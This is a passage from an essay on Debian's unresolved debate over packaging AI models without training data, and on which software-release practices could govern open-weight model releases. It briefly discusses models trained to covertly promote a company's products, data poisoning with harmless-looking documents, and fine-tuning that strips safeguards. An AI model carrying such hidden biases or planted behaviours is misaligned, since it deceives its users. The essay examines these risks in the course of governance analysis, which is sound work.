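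In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open source, was finishing a definition for AI that doesn't require developers to publish the training data. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), Debian developers disagreed even about who should decide whether to accept models released without that data. Stefano Zacchiroli thought the decision clearly belonged to the team that approves new packages, since it already checks their licences. Another participant thought these models were so plainly incompatible with Debian's free software guidelines that accepting one would go beyond interpreting them.

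Mo Zhou tried to settle the question by a vote of all Debian developers. Zhou's *Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models* (2025) would have kept a model out of the main section, even if its licence was free, if its creators had not published the original training data or the training program. Eight Debian developers seconded it, three more than the rules require. In an appendix on Debian's website, Zhou conceded that almost no useful model could then enter the main section, and that critics would call Debian too conservative. He also counted it a benefit that Debian's many mirror sites wouldn't have to store packages of 10 gigabytes or more.

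The proposal would also have affected packages that Debian already distributes. One participant asked how many of them contained such models, because each of those would immediately have had a release-critical bug.

Russ Allbery, a long-standing developer, argued for requiring the training data in a reply to the proposal (Allbery, 2025). He wrote that source code should show how someone built the software as well as let people change it, and that weights don't show this. He was also worried about tampering. A company might train its model to praise its own products, for example, and free software has always allowed others to find and remove such things. He wrote that this would be difficult even with the training data, but that without it people would have to reverse-engineer the model. He objected, too, to training on artists' work without their consent.

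Later research only partly supports Allbery's point about tampering, because poisoned documents may be very few and, as Clarke and colleagues found, can look harmless. If a model's data is public, people can search it for these documents, and the search is much easier once they know what to look for, but public data does not guarantee that the model is clean.

Zacchiroli argued that excluding these models would do little for users' freedom. In a message that Allbery quoted in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data* (2025), he expected programs to download the models automatically anyway, from somewhere less secure than Debian's archive. He also expected that maintainers would have more work, and that people content to fine-tune a model would no longer find what they needed in Debian. Allbery answered that the same was true of NVIDIA's proprietary graphics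 drivers, which many users need and which Debian still keeps out of its main section. He thought that if models are useful but not free, Debian could give them a separate section, as it has done for firmware.

Thorsten Glaser's stricter *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025) would have required developers to obtain all their training material legally and honour its licences. Models that did not meet these conditions could not have entered even Debian's non-free section.

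Zhou withdrew the proposal in May 2025 because the developers were "underprepared to vote". Allbery (2025), in *withdrawing Proposal A*, agreed, and observed that people often don't think a question through until somebody formally proposes a vote. Glaser resubmitted his version in February 2026, according to *GR -- Allow AI-Assisted Contributions* (2026). The resolution Debian's developers passed that August covers only contributions written with AI and leaves the existing rules on software freedom unchanged, so Debian still has no project-wide answer more than two years after the argument began.

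Zhou's rule would have excluded gpt-oss, because OpenAI keeps the model's training data private. BLOOM is already non-free under Debian's existing rules, because its licence forbids certain uses. Apertus might have passed, but Debian would also need the right to redistribute the training data under a free licence, and text collected from the web rarely has one.

### Which release practices carry over

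Debian's written criteria are probably the easiest practice to borrow. OpenAI had set its thresholds for High capability before it tested gpt-oss, so when reviewers asked for a change, it could reply that this was the wrong time. But it had no fixed threshold for judging whether the release would also significantly advance open models, and the set of rival models grew during the tests. A developer could freeze the tests, thresholds and comparison models on an announced date, then allow only changes that make the criteria stricter, much as Debian's freeze rules tighten as a release approaches.

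The contents of Debian's list carry over less well, because nearly everything on it protects the person who installs the package. A model that gives good advice on making a pathogen would pass, because it works well for its user even though it endangers other people. Developers would need to write criteria for harm to others almost from scratch.

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form called the Safety Card that would cover some of this. Developers would tick boxes to show whether they had repeated the safety tests after each later stage of training and compared the model with the one it came from. The card would also include a warning that people can remove the safeguards and that derivatives don't automatically keep them. Makers of derivatives could see from the form what nobody has checked. An empty box wouldn't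 stop a release, but a model hub could refuse to list a model until its developer had completed certain boxes, which would bring the form closer to Debian's list.

Debian can also remove a faulty package and release everything else, but developers can't leave out part of a model in the last week. If the model fails one criterion, they have to retrain it, wait or publish it anyway, so they are under more pressure to explain away a bad result. They can relieve some of that pressure by publishing a smaller version first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 in 2019.

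A named release team helps most if its members can refuse a release. Debian's release managers don't write most of the software they judge, and they answer publicly for each exception they grant. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which reviewed the gpt-oss tests, is internal to the company. A developer could let two or three outsiders delay a release for a fixed time, perhaps a month, while they explain their objection. The developer would still make the final decision, but any override would have to be public.

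Debian's bug tracker shows every objection as soon as someone files it. Doing the same for models could be dangerous, because a good objection might explain exactly how to get a model's help with a weapon. OpenAI's appendix is a reasonable compromise. The company summarised the urgent objections and its answers without giving instructions, and it kept the retrained models private. It could have listed the other eight rejected recommendations in the same way.

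Early access has the most obvious software precedent, the linux-distros list. Hosting companies would again get access first. Public AI, a hosting service, offered Apertus 1.5 on the day of its release, so it must have had the model beforehand. Makers of popular derivatives could use a few weeks' notice to test whether their own training removes the model's safeguards.

But a leak would do more damage than it does on linux-distros, because a leaked checkpoint stays public. In early 2023 Meta gave researchers access to its first LLaMA models on request, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights publicly. Early access to weights therefore makes sense only after the developer has finished the dangerous-capability tests and is willing to see the model published. Before that, outsiders can try the model on the developer's servers, and even retrain it there if the developer allows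 it, without ever holding a copy. This hosted access is the closest open-weight developers can get to the kernel's release candidates.

### Should a community decide?

The best reason to give a community more control is that companies have too much at stake in the decision. Goldman (2025), in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*, reported that OpenAI wanted to stop being on the "wrong side of history" while keeping its most valuable technology private. OpenAI had already announced the model and postponed it twice. Its staff seem to have tested it seriously, but they were judging a model their employer wanted to release. Debian's release managers gain nothing from letting a bad package through. Outsiders also know things that insiders don't, and OpenAI's outside reviewers improved the tests even though they had only a draft and an hour of questions.

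A company that decides alone can also cite safety as its reason for withholding a model when it is mainly protecting its business. A group with access to the evidence could challenge that claim.

Slow decisions are less of a problem for open-weight releases than they look, because a developer can publish a model a month late but can't take it back once it is out. Community decisions do take time. Debian's trixie release took almost five months from the start of the freeze, and the project's developers haven't settled the question of training data in two years. Competitors can also move faster, and two competing models came out during OpenAI's tests alone. Delay does some harm to users and may lose a small developer its lead, but both harms are far less serious than releasing a model that helps someone make a weapon.

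The objection that nobody would be responsible is harder to answer. People harmed by a company's model know whom to sue, whatever their chances, but if a thousand volunteers approve a release by majority vote, each can say they had only one vote. BigScience was not even a legal entity. Public institutions such as those behind Apertus are a partial answer, since they have addresses and budgets and are accountable to governments. Giving outside reviewers the power to delay a release would still leave the developer liable for the final decision.

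Secrecy also limits how large the group can be. To judge a dangerous model properly, people need to see what it can do, and a few people could keep that secret but a thousand can't. Linux distributions have trusted several dozen people with unfixed flaws since 2011, with some lapses, and OpenAI's reviewers saw unpublished details of the training data. A community could elect or appoint a few people to see the evidence and let everyone read their conclusion. Most members would have to take the verdict on trust, as Debian's users do with embargoed security fixes. Debian's users normally get the evidence when the embargo ends, but these members never would.

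The members of an open project may also be the wrong people to ask. They mostly join because they believe in openness, and the people a weapon might harm have no vote. In the messages about Zhou's proposal, Debian's developers argued about source code, copyright, advertising and mirror space. They hardly discussed whether a model might be too dangerous to distribute, which is natural for people who assemble operating systems. So a community body would need biosecurity and security experts with real power to object, and probably a rule that makes it easier to stop a release than to approve one. Debian already has a similar rule, which lets ten developers suspend a project leader's decision until a vote.

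A community controls only its own releases, however careful it is. If several developers can each publish a similarly dangerous model, the one most optimistic about the risks decides for everyone, and a community that refuses only delays the release of such a model. OpenAI used this reasoning when it compared its model with rival models. Refusing still gives hosts, governments and hospitals time to prepare. It matters most when no comparable model is public yet, because the developer's decision then determines whether the capability becomes public at all.
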